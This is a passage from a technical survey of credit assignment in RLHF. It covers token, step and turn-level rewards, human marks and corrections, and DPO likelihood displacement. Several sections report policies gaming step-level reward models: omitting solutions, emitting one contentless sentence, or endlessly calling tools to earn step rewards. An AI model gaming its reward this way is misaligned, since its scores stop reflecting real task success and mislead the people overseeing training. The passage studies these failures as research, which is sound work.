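In a question-answering test with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, RED raised the average reward from 1.46 with ordinary PPO to 3.48. GPT-4 preferred the RED-trained model to the starting model 59.5% of the time, compared with 33.5% for the PPO-trained model. Results with LLaMA 3 were weaker. The share of wins rose from 38% to 44.5%, but losses also rose, from 25.5% to 31.5%. On summaries, wins fell from 79% to 78.5%.

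Li and colleagues also tested Attention Based Credit on question answering, where it did worse than ordinary PPO, with an average reward of −0.43 on the first model. They suggest that attention doesn't reliably show what a reward model's score depends on.

Another experiment added random noise to RED's token rewards and adjusted the last one to keep the total the same. RED still did better than a single final reward, even when the noise was as large as the normal variation between token rewards. The RED paper presents this as evidence that the method is robust to noise. Together with the results for evenly spread rewards, it also suggests that some of the benefit comes from giving the algorithm rewards earlier, whether or not they fall on the right tokens.

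RED measures what each token adds to the score in the order the policy wrote the tokens, which can make the credit arbitrary. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point to a response that contains both a reason and a conclusion, and nothing to a response with only one of them. RED gives the whole point to whichever comes second. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average what each part adds over every possible order, so the reason and the conclusion would each get half a point. Parts that contribute equally get equal credit, parts that contribute nothing get none, and the credits add up to the total score.

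SCAR, a 2025 method that Zhang describes, applies this idea to segments of a response. An exact calculation for n segments needs 2ⁿ scores, which is over a million for 20 segments, so SCAR estimates the values from a sample of them. It also has to score responses with parts missing, which a reward model trained on complete responses may score inaccurately.

### Credit for sentences and turns

Dividing credit more finely does not always help. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that because people judge claims and sentences, dividing one noisy score among individual tokens mostly amplifies the noise. Their method deletes single words from each sentence, measures how the reward model's score changes, and uses those changes to divide the score among sentences. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, within limits that keep any token from dominating.

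They tested it on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It won about 53% of comparisons with ordinary training and lost 36.5%. The margin over SCAR was smaller, at about 48% to 43%, and almost disappeared when a reward model was the judge. Dividing credit only among tokens was more likely to make early training unstable at high learning rates, which supports their argument. Like attention weights, the shares are never negative, so a sound sentence in a bad response still counts against the policy.

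For agents, the turn is a natural intermediate unit. *How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents FACTOR, which assigns credit to each action and then divides it among the action's tokens. FACTOR restores the environment at two earlier points in each run, samples four short continuations from each point, and uses the results to train a value function. An action's credit is the change in value it brings, and the credits for a run add up exactly to the run's overall advantage. A teacher model that is given the environment's reply then divides each action's credit among its tokens without changing the total.

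FACTOR improved success rates over SERL, an earlier method with a similar teacher, by 2.2 percentage points on household tasks (ALFWorld), 2.4 on online shopping (WebShop) and 4.2 on science tasks (ScienceWorld). Most of the improvement came from the credit for actions. Removing it lowered success rates by 2.1, 1.9 and 3.5 points, while removing the division among tokens lowered them by 1.6 and 2.1 points on the last two tasks and slightly raised them on the first. Shuffling the credits among actions lowered the success rate on ScienceWorld by 4.0 points, so the placement of credit mattered there. FACTOR needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as SERL and took 1.25 times as long.

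Learned value functions have also done well here, despite the poor results for PPO in mathematics. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train one network with two outputs, one predicting the reward before each turn and the other before each token. They combine the resulting advantages as

A = A(turn) + α × (A(token) − its mean over the turn)

where α is a constant that they set for each task. Subtracting the mean leaves the turn's overall credit unchanged, while individual tokens can still get more or less than average, or even the opposite sign. In a WebShop test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this formula gave a success rate of 72.8%, against 55.0% without subtracting the mean.

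| Success rate, 7-billion-parameter model | GRPO | GiGPO | VETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.2% | 95.5% |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 75.2% | 76.0% |
| ScienceWorld | 38.1% | 40.2% | 52.2% |

GiGPO extends GRPO by also comparing actions taken from the same state in different runs. The GRPO and GiGPO figures for the first two tasks come from an earlier paper, so those comparisons are less direct. Turn-PPO, which learns values for turns only, reached 94.3% on ALFWorld and 50.7% on ScienceWorld. As with FACTOR, most of the gain seems to come from telling turns apart, and less from telling tokens apart within a turn.

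The extra network doesn't have to be large. VETTA's value network did better with 2 layers than with 28, and using the smaller network cut the time spent on it by about 90%.

### What redistribution can't add

Attention Based Credit, RED, SCAR and S2T-RLHF all divide a score that the reward model already gives. They collect no further human feedback, so they can't recover a reason for a preference that the reward model failed to learn. They also pass on its mistakes. If a reward model gives longer responses higher scores, the score rises as the policy adds padding, and RED rewards the padding as it appears. Chen, Zhu and colleagues state that dividing a reward does not correct a faulty reward model.

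Chan and colleagues note that more efficient training could increase over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. They saw no more of it than with ordinary training, but did not study the question fully. A higher score can also come with a loss of safety. In one safety experiment by Li and colleagues, RED raised the average helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27, but the share of safe responses fell from 44% to 37%. Safety improved in their other comparisons.

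Continuations do add information, because each one is a new trial. If the policy solves the problem in eight of nine attempts started before a step and in none started after it, those results provide evidence about the step that the original score did not contain. With nine continuations per step, a ten-step response needs about 90 extra partial responses. The quality of the evidence also depends on how the continuations are scored. An answer checker can show which step lost the right answer, while a biased reward model shows only which step lowered its own score.

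### When outcomes can't settle the credit

Zhang proves that, for some tasks, one can't even tell from a log of text, actions and outcomes whether an action helped or harmed. In the proof's example, the text in an agent's log is always the same. The agent takes actions 0 and 1 half the time each, and it always succeeds. A hidden state, such as which version of a web page loaded, determines which action the agent takes. The table shows two worlds that would produce this log.

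| Hidden state | Action taken | Result | Result of the other action in world 1 | Result of the other action in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | success | success | failure |
| 1 | 1 | success | failure | success |

In world 1, action 1 would succeed in both states and action 0 in only one, so action 1 raises the chance of success by a half, whereas in world 2 it lowers the chance by a half. The logs are identical in both worlds, so more data of the same kind would not show which world we are in.

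Zhang also says that an action's credit can be measured if an experimenter restores the complete state just before the action, then runs both the original action and an alternative drawn from a stated distribution. Everything afterwards, including the policy and the scoring, must follow the same rules in both cases. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the action's credit relative to that alternative. The estimate depends on the alternative chosen. For example, writing 112 is worse than writing 102 but no worse than writing 114.

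This is fairly easy for a written answer, because the text is almost the whole state, though Zhang notes that feeding text back into a model can give slightly different results from resuming the original computation. For an agent, one also has to restore its files, web pages and other surroundings, as FACTOR does. When this isn't done, Zhang treats estimates from value networks and reward models as substitutes for credit that still need checking against such experiments.

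The result doesn't overturn the argument that averaging corrects GRPO's errors. In the example, the hidden state influences the agent's choice of action. If a policy instead chooses at random, with probabilities that depend only on the logged text, nothing hidden affects its choices, and comparing the outcomes of those choices is a fair experiment. The problem arises when the log omits something the agent could see, which is most likely when the records come from a person or another system.

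## Marking the faulty step or passage

A mark shows where the error in a response is, which a score for the whole response does not. If a teacher puts a cross beside 17 × 6 = 112, the learning algorithm doesn't have to infer from thousands of other responses that the multiplication was wrong. But people can mark only a small share of the responses a policy generates during training, so most methods train a reward model to imitate the marks and use it to score the rest.

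### A reward at the end of each passage

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The language model's main task was to answer questions in a few sentences using supplied passages. Workers read one response per question, highlighted the errors and labeled each by type. They often disagreed about where an error began and ended, so the researchers assigned each highlight to the sentence, or part of a sentence, that contained it.

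| Type of error | Unit that the reward model scores | Agreement between two workers | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence | 83% | 69.6% |
| Wrong or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole response | 85% | 70.9% (on pairs) |

A reward model trained on ordinary preferences between whole responses ranked only 57.2% of pairs correctly, so the narrower questions seem easier to learn. However, the figure for facts makes the method look slightly better than it is, because about 68% of the training sentences had no factual error and a model that never reported one would do fairly well.

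During training, each reward model pays its score on the last token of the unit it covers:

rₜ = Σₖ wₖ Rₖ(unit ending at t) − β log( π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ) )

The sum covers the reward models that have a unit ending at token t, and wₖ is the weight the developer gives to each. For the first two types of error, R is +1 if the reward model detects no error and −1 if it detects one. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy π₀.

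In the pens problem, a reward model for facts with a weight of 0.5 would give −0.5 after the line with 112 and +0.5 after each of the other two lines, whose arithmetic is correct. If the policy gets the multiplication right 60% of the time and always gets the rest right, the expected total reward is 1.1. Writing 112 lowers that to 0.5, an advantage of −0.6, while the subtraction and division each have an advantage of 0. A perfect value function gave the same figures earlier, but it had to predict at the first line that the answer would be wrong, whereas this reward model penalizes the faulty line directly.

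Wu and colleagues first tested the timing of the reward without new human labels, by training GPT-2 to write less toxic text with an existing toxicity detector as the reward model. One version received a single score at the end, while the other received the change in toxicity after each sentence, much as RED does for tokens. Average toxicity, taking the worst of four samples, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with sentence scores. The version trained on sentence scores also wrote more fluently.

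The question-answering experiment did use marks, but its result is less clear. On 200 questions, judges preferred the policy trained on marks 61 times and the one trained on preferences 49 times, and called the other 90 ties. A margin that small could easily be chance. The policy trained on marks won more clearly on completeness, by 39 to 19, but the completeness reward covers the whole response, and the researchers built its training pairs from corrected versions that the workers had also written. Factual errors fell too, which is better evidence for the marks. However, the experiment changed where the reward was applied, split it into types and used corrections all at once, so its results can't be attributed to the marks alone.

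Separate rewards also have to be balanced. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened answers by about a third but made them less factual and less complete. The policy copied long stretches of the source passages without the relevance model, and it answered directly and invented facts without the factuality model.

Workers took about six minutes per question to mark and correct one response, the same time they took to compare four responses for the preferences. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

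### Human labels for steps in mathematics

Mathematical solutions already come in steps, so they were an obvious place to try marking faulty steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared step labels with final-answer checks on school mathematics. They showed annotators a model's solution beside a reference solution and asked them to mark the first major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. The annotators marked 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels.

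Researchers have since disagreed about how to treat the steps after a mistake. Uesato and colleagues labelled them all incorrect, because their label records whether the solution so far is correct. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI stopped labelling at the first wrong step. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks the steps of laboratory protocols, does not count a later step as wrong merely because an earlier one was.

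| Step | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues | *BioPRM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 6 = 112 | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| 112 − 30 = 82 | incorrect | no label | correct |
| 82 ÷ 8 = 10.25 | incorrect | no label | correct |

After an error in the multiplication, only the last convention distinguishes a sound subtraction from a faulty one. The first convention trains a reward model to judge whether the solution is still on track, which is closer to what automatic labels from continuations measure.

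At first, human step labels seemed to add little. Uesato and colleagues had a policy write 96 solutions to each problem and used a reward model to help choose one. The chosen answer was wrong 14.1% of the time when the reward model was trained on step labels, and 14.8% when it was trained only on whether final answers were right. Among chosen solutions with the right answer, 3.5% contained a faulty step with the first reward model and 4.4% with the second, a difference well within the noise.

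The reason may be that the second reward model had largely learned to identify correct steps, although it was trained only on final-answer labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels just 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than computing the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a good answer.

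A solution sometimes reaches the right answer through a faulty step. When a policy learned directly from final answers, with no reward model, 19.8% of its correct solutions contained a faulty step. In one, about someone who uses 6 face masks a day, the policy wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the right total for two days. A person marking the steps would mark that statement wrong, but a check of the final answer gives the solution full marks.

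Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems. Annotators had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of test questions before labelling most of the dataset. The researchers mainly showed annotators solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that had a wrong final answer, since the model must have missed a mistake in each. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

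Choosing from up to 1,860 attempts at each test problem, the resulting reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. On recent science and mathematics exams it picked correctly 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. Those two models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison in which a large reward model supplied the labels instead of people. Training on step labels gave better results at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning where an attempt failed is much more informative than learning only that it failed. They think the DeepMind study found no such gap because it had too few step labels.

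These results are about choosing among finished solutions. Training a policy on the reward model's scores, which Lightman and colleagues did not do, turned out to be much harder.

### Step scores as training rewards

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, tried step-level reward models while developing its R1 reasoning model but dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. It is also hard to decide whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And a policy trained on a learned reward model will find ways to exploit it, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek still found step-level models good for reranking finished responses and guiding a search. For mathematics, it trained R1 on a simple check of the final answer.

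*PRO-Step* (2026) supports the second reason. It had a language model label the steps of a system that searches for documents before it answers. A stronger model then audited the labels, with agreement measured by kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they added useful new information. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, so the last figure is rough, but it suggests that whether a step is correct is a much clearer question than whether it is useful.

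In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), Juneja, Nathani and Wang avoided the cost of having people label steps. They trained one model to write errors that would fool the reward model, while the reward model learned to catch them. The method raised problem-solving accuracy by 3.4 percentage points over the best existing step-level reward model.

The third reason, exploitation, has received the most study. One cause is the way algorithms combine step scores. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three policies. PURE, their method of using the lowest future step score instead of the sum, also gives a return of 0 to steps after the worst one. Suppose a response to the pens problem opens with a harmless remark, and the reward model gives +1 to each sound step and −1 to the faulty one:

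| Step | Score | Return by summing | Return under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First, let's count the pens." | +1 | 2 | −1 |
| 17 × 6 = 112 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 112 − 30 = 82 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| 82 ÷ 8 = 10.25 | +1 | 1 | 0 |

Summing adds 1 to the total for every extra remark of the first kind, while PURE adds nothing. But under PURE, the opening remark is also penalized for the faulty multiplication.

The policies that Cheng and colleagues trained by summing step scores exploited this. They learned to write the preliminary thinking, which scored well, and to leave out the solution, where they lost points. Training collapsed almost from the start. Policies trained with PURE matched the accuracy of those trained on final-answer checks in about 30% as many training steps. The best policy was trained on step scores combined with answer checks for a tenth of the problems, and averaged 53.3% on five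 benchmarks.

PURE has not solved the problem, however. Cheng and colleagues still saw policies collapse into responses of one step or none. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) used PURE with a reward model trained on step labels, and one policy collapsed in under 50 iterations, while a smaller one lasted several hundred. Policies were less prone to collapse when the reward model was trained without step labels.

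Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small policy on problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, using only step-level reward models. With one reward model, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4%. They then reworded the policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and the rewording lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from style.

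With the other reward model, the score reached the maximum within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The researchers were scoring each response by its worst step, as PURE does, and this response had no bad step because it made no mathematical claims.

This test was harsh because no answer check penalized the empty response, and because the policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and could initially solve almost none of the problems, so it would seldom have been able to reason better. But similar failures occur with agents on more ordinary tasks. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), step rewards kept rising while the success rate peaked and then fell, and training several reward models on different parts of the data did not prevent this.

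*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found the same pattern in agents that edit video. Late in training, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence, which earned step rewards, but often stopped before committing to a final edit. It did worse than an agent trained on outcomes alone on every type of task except one, called Fine Cut. The researchers then reduced the weight on step rewards to zero between the 20th and 30th updates. On Fine Cut, this schedule raised the score by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for training on outcomes alone.

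Step scores are therefore probably most useful early in training or alongside a reliable check of the outcome. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also rates rewards based on verified outcomes as harder to exploit. For most essays and advice, developers have no reliable way to check the outcome.

### Marks with reasons on long answers

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) tried marks on answers of this kind without training a reward model. They had GPT-4.1 write demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, encyclopedia pages and research papers. One question asked for a staff training programme based on a review. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters then wrote two answers to each question.

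Four annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better answer. The researchers had compiled the list from a pilot study in which three other people explained their marks in their own words. It has 19 reasons for disliking a passage, including factual errors, wordiness, misuse of the source and a lack of depth. On 277 responses, the annotators marked 1,303 passages they disliked and 145 they liked. The marks were not very precise, averaging about 80 words each, so the reasons probably helped a good deal in identifying the fault.

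The same Llama model then rewrote each response, repairing one disliked passage at a time from beginning to end. It could see the source document and all the annotator's marks and reasons. Each repair gave a preference pair, with the version after it preferred to the version before, and these pairs trained the policy directly. (Near-identical pairs cause trouble for some training methods, and the researchers chose a method that suited them.)

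To compare policies, four people judged 263 pairs of answers to 40 new prompts, and GPT-4 judged 2,898 pairs. The table gives the results as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Training data | Number of pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitating the final rewrites | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary preferences | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
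| Original and first repair | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Sample of single repairs | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All single repairs | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The lead of 169 points over ordinary preferences means that human judges would choose the better policy's answer about 73% of the time. This estimate is uncertain because there were so few prompts, and its 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead was 253 points, with an interval of 207 to 291, so it is fairly clear which policy is better.

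It is harder to tell what produced the lead, because the method combines marks, reasons and rewriting. In other rows, a sample of 277 single repairs did almost as well as all 1,303, so the extra pairs contributed little. Working in small steps made no clear difference either, since pairs of originals and final rewrites scored about the same. The policy that imitated the good rewrites was no better than the original Llama, so the contrast between the faulty and repaired versions seems to be what mattered.

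More surprisingly, the pairs for first repairs did much worse than the sample of single repairs from all parts of the response, even though both kinds of pair differ by only one repair. This is probably because the first disliked passage tends to come near the beginning, so a policy trained only on first repairs learns little about the rest of the response.

The study did not include a set of rewrites made without the marks. If the researchers had asked Llama to improve its own answers, some of the resulting pairs would have been useful too. The 169 points therefore reflect the combined effect of the human marks, the reasons and the policy's own rewriting, and nobody can yet say how much each contributed. CH-Wang and colleagues raise the related questions of whether annotators could skip the reasons and whether a language model could supply the marks.

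Adding marks and reasons to a preference increased the time to annotate a pair of responses by only 9%, from 419 to 455 seconds. Annotators spend most of that time reading two long answers carefully, which they have to do in either case. The full procedure also yields about ten training pairs, compared with one from a preference alone, though the researchers caution against simply counting pairs.

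On the 100 items that all the annotators labelled, they agreed moderately on which response was better (kappa 0.47), but their agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this needn't mean the annotators disagreed. The annotators weren't asked to mark every fault, so two of them could mark different passages and each accept the other's marks as fair. That's plausible, but CH-Wang and colleagues did not ask the annotators whether they accepted each other's marks. Wu and colleagues asked workers to find every error of a few defined types. Those workers also disagreed about boundaries, but they agreed on 83% of sentence parts. About half the parts contained an error, so guessing would have given about 50%. The low agreement in CH-Wang and colleagues' study may therefore come more from its open question, "what did you dislike?", than from marking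 passages.

### What a mark leaves out

Marking 17 × 6 = 112 as wrong makes 112 less likely, but does not identify 102 as the correct answer. Suppose the policy gives 112 a probability of 0.90, 122 a probability of 0.08 and 102 a probability of 0.02. When a policy-gradient update lowers the probability of 112, over four fifths of the lost probability goes to 122, because 122 was already more likely than 102. The policy has to sample 102 before a reward model can reinforce it, and on a harder problem it may never sample the correct answer. CH-Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by having the policy write a replacement, which works only if the policy can correct the fault once someone has pointed it out.

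Omissions pose a different problem because there is no text to mark. A response that ignores the 30 pens might read 17 × 6 = 102, then 102 ÷ 8 = 12.75. Both calculations are right. An annotator could put the cross beside the division, but the policy may then learn to avoid dividing. Omissions were common in the data of Wu and colleagues, whose workers judged 75% of responses incomplete. The workers instead marked the sentences in the source passages that the response had left out, which is possible only when a source contains the answer.

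Annotators for PRM800K could label a step neutral if it was correct but did not move the solution forward. When Lightman and colleagues turned the labels into scores, they got the best results by counting neutral steps as good. This did no harm when the scores were used to choose among finished solutions, but a policy trained on them could keep getting good scores from neutral steps indefinitely. The one-sentence answer that Tiwari and colleagues saw is an extreme case of this.

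Some faults also don't lie in a single passage. If the first paragraph of an answer recommends a course of action and the fourth advises against it, an annotator could mark either, and the right repair depends on which is correct. CH-Wang and colleagues separately asked their annotators what they disliked about each response as a whole, but the rewriting used only the comments on highlighted passages. Wu and colleagues did train on a judgement of how complete the whole response was. They gave that reward only at the last token, so the algorithm again has to determine which earlier tokens contributed to it.

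## Corrections and edits

In a correction, the teacher repairs the learner's own response. Unlike a mark, this gives the learner replacement text to use as a target. Comparing the two versions shows where the teacher made changes, and the changes imply that the teacher prefers the new version.

The location is less exact than it looks, because in the pens problem changing 112 to 102 also changes the lines that depend on it:

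| Original | Correction |
|---|---|
| 17 × 6 = **112** | 17 × 6 = **102** |
| **112** − 30 = **82** | **102** − 30 = **72** |
| **82** ÷ 8 = **10.25** | **72** ÷ 8 = **9** |

Five of the nine numbers differ, so a program that penalized every difference would also penalize a correct subtraction and a correct division. Penalizing only the first difference would work here, but it would miss any later, unrelated mistake.

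### Imitating the new version or contrasting it with the old

The simplest way to learn from a correction is to train the policy to imitate the corrected text. Imitation raises the logit of the target token in proportion to one minus its probability. If the policy gives 102 a probability of 0.02 after "17 × 6 =", as before, the factor is 0.98. If it gives 72 a probability of 0.95 after "102 − 30 =", the factor is only 0.05. Most of the change therefore happens at the multiplication, even though nobody marked the mistake. But an equally improbable synonym that the teacher happened to like would get just as large an update.

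Imitation makes no use of the original. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both versions, treating them as a preference pair. It takes the Bradley-Terry loss and replaces the reward model's score with a quantity computed from the policy itself:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)] )

Here y⁺ is the corrected response, y⁻ is the original, π₀ is the starting policy and β is a constant. At the multiplication step, this raises the logit of 102 and lowers the logit of 112 by equal amounts, whereas penalizing 112 would mainly have made the other wrong answer, 122, more likely. Developers can also train a reward model on corrected pairs, as Metz and colleagues did for simulated robots and vehicles.

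Corrected pairs also reduce the ambiguity of ordinary preferences. A correction that changes only the numbers leaves length and politeness almost the same, so the credit goes to correctness.

### Improvements that fall short of the best

A teacher who repairs a response may not produce the best possible one. In 2012, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, showed that a learner can manage without it. In coactive learning, the system proposes something, such as a ranking of web pages, and the user returns a version that is somewhat better. The system scores each proposal as a weighted sum of its features, φ, and updates the weights by

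w ← w + φ(user's version) − φ(system's version)

Features that the user increased gain weight, and features that the user reduced lose it.

The guarantee depends on how much of the possible improvement the user makes. If a proposal is worth 2 to the user, the user's version is worth 4 and the best proposal would be worth 10, the user has closed a quarter of the gap. Suppose the user always closes at least a fraction α of this gap, and the user's true values are a weighted sum of the features. Then the average shortfall from the best proposal over T rounds is at most a constant divided by α√T. Small improvements are enough for the shortfall to approach zero, but learning can be slow. A user who closes a tenth of the gap may need 100 times as many rounds for the same guarantee as one who closes all of it.

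Shivaswamy and Joachims checked the assumption on records of 16 students using Google. They moved each student's clicked results to the top of the list and compared the new order with the original, using relevance judgements from five assessors. The new order was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%.

*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to robot arms. If a robot planned to carry a knife too close to a flower, for example, the user could move one point on the planned path. Demonstrating the whole movement would have required the user to set every joint of the arm at every moment.

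A person can also correct a robot by pushing it while it works. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) treat a push as evidence of what the person wants and derive essentially the same update. But pushes can have unintended effects. Someone who pushes the arm to bring a cup closer to the table may also tilt the cup, and the robot may then learn that the person wants it tilted. They therefore update only the feature that changed most.

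They tested this with 12 people. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, the robot learned the person's objective better by updating one feature at a time. When only the height was wrong, this rule protected the angle but learned the height less accurately than updating all the features at once. In both tasks, it produced fewer updates in the wrong direction. The rule works only if the feature that changes most is the one the person meant to correct, so it fails when a small correction forces larger changes in other features.

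### Correcting descriptions of images

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used human corrections as feedback for models that describe images. These models often mentioned objects not in the picture. Annotators rewrote the false passages in about 1,400 responses, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages each. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 16.5% numbers.

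The researchers trained the policy with a version of DPO that gives changed tokens more weight. In place of the response's ordinary log-probability, it uses

(1/N) × [ Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ Σ log p(changed tokens) ]

with γ = 5. N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of changed ones. This weighting suits image descriptions, because replacing a dog with a cat usually leaves the rest of the description intact. It would work less well for the pens problem. Counting only the numbers, the faulty 112 would have 17% of the total weight, compared with 11% without the weighting, and most of the extra weight would go to numbers that merely followed from it.

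Training reduced the share of responses with invented objects from 50.5% to 12.2% on a standard benchmark. In a human evaluation of 146 responses, the share with false statements about objects fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. The researchers also trained versions without some parts of the method, with these results for false statements of every kind:

| Training | Responses with a false statement |
|---|---|
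| None (original model) | 74.7% |
| Existing dataset of questions about images, no corrections | 65.1% |
| Full method, but with ordinary DPO | 57.5% |
| Full method | 55.5% |

Half of the improvement came without any corrections. The corrections probably account for most of the rest, but the extra weight on changed tokens made a difference of only about three responses out of 146, which could easily be chance.

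Corrections also seemed to need less data than rankings. Two hundred corrections reduced false statements about as much as roughly 2,000 rankings of whole responses. The rankings came from another project, though, so the datasets may have differed in other ways.

### When the corrected version becomes less likely too

DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response, which here is the corrected one. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the corrected and original responses, each measured relative to the starting policy. If the log-probability of the corrected response falls by 4 and that of the original falls by 11, the loss still decreases. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse than both. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement.

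This happens because training can't adjust each logit separately. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and has another list for each token. A token's logit is the inner product of the two lists, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Training the model to prefer one token over another moves the hidden state along the first token's list minus the second's. The subtraction cancels whatever the two lists have in common, so this direction may point away from both.

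In an invented example with three tokens, each list has two numbers, which stand roughly for agreement and emphasis. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction (−2, 0) − (−3, 1) = (1, −1), for example, from (−0.5, −2) to (0.5, −3).

| Token | Its list | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 0) | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
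| Never | (−3, 1) | −0.5 | −4.5 | 0.16 | 0.004 |
| Yes | (2, 0) | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.88 |

"No" is now 33 times as likely as "Never", up from 4.5 times, so the training has raised the ratio it was meant to raise. But "Yes" has become the most likely answer, because "No" is less negative than "Never" and the hidden state has moved towards agreement.

Razin and colleagues saw this in real models. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" for a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

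For longer responses, their theory also points to the similarity between the hidden states of the two versions. If S⁺ and S⁻ are the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and rejected responses, their measure is

S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²

where the dot is an inner product and ‖S⁺‖² is the inner product of S⁺ with itself. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from ordinary preference data. The higher a group's score on this measure, the more the preferred responses lost probability, while in the lowest-scoring groups they gained. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict the losses, so similar wording alone doesn't explain the problem.

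CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO training on their single repairs could break down completely. Of the four losses they tried, APO-down gave the best validation results for every kind of repaired pair, while DPO did best on ordinary preferences. Near-identical pairs also occur in ordinary data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) gives an example in which both responses say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the preferred one adds that Dan is the protagonist.

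*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that interference between pairs is another possible cause of displacement. In the paper, one training step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred response and of others with similar meanings. Over many pairs, these side effects can conflict.

When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so the training often taught the model to prefer one refusal over another.

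They tried two remedies on these data. One added an imitation term to the loss, which rewards a higher probability for the preferred response itself. The other kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, adjusted for length. Both prevented the fall, and filtering raised refusals more. Unlike the imitation term, however, filtering discards similar pairs, so it may suit corrections poorly, since a good correction changes as little as possible.

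### Edits by professional writers and ordinary users

Many people correct AI-written text at work, but research on editing began with paid experts. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs written by language models. Other experts largely preferred the edited versions. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), the same researchers used an enlarged collection to train reward models for writing quality. Their best model agreed with 74% of the judgements in a benchmark of 4,729 pairs, while general-purpose models of the time did little better than chance.

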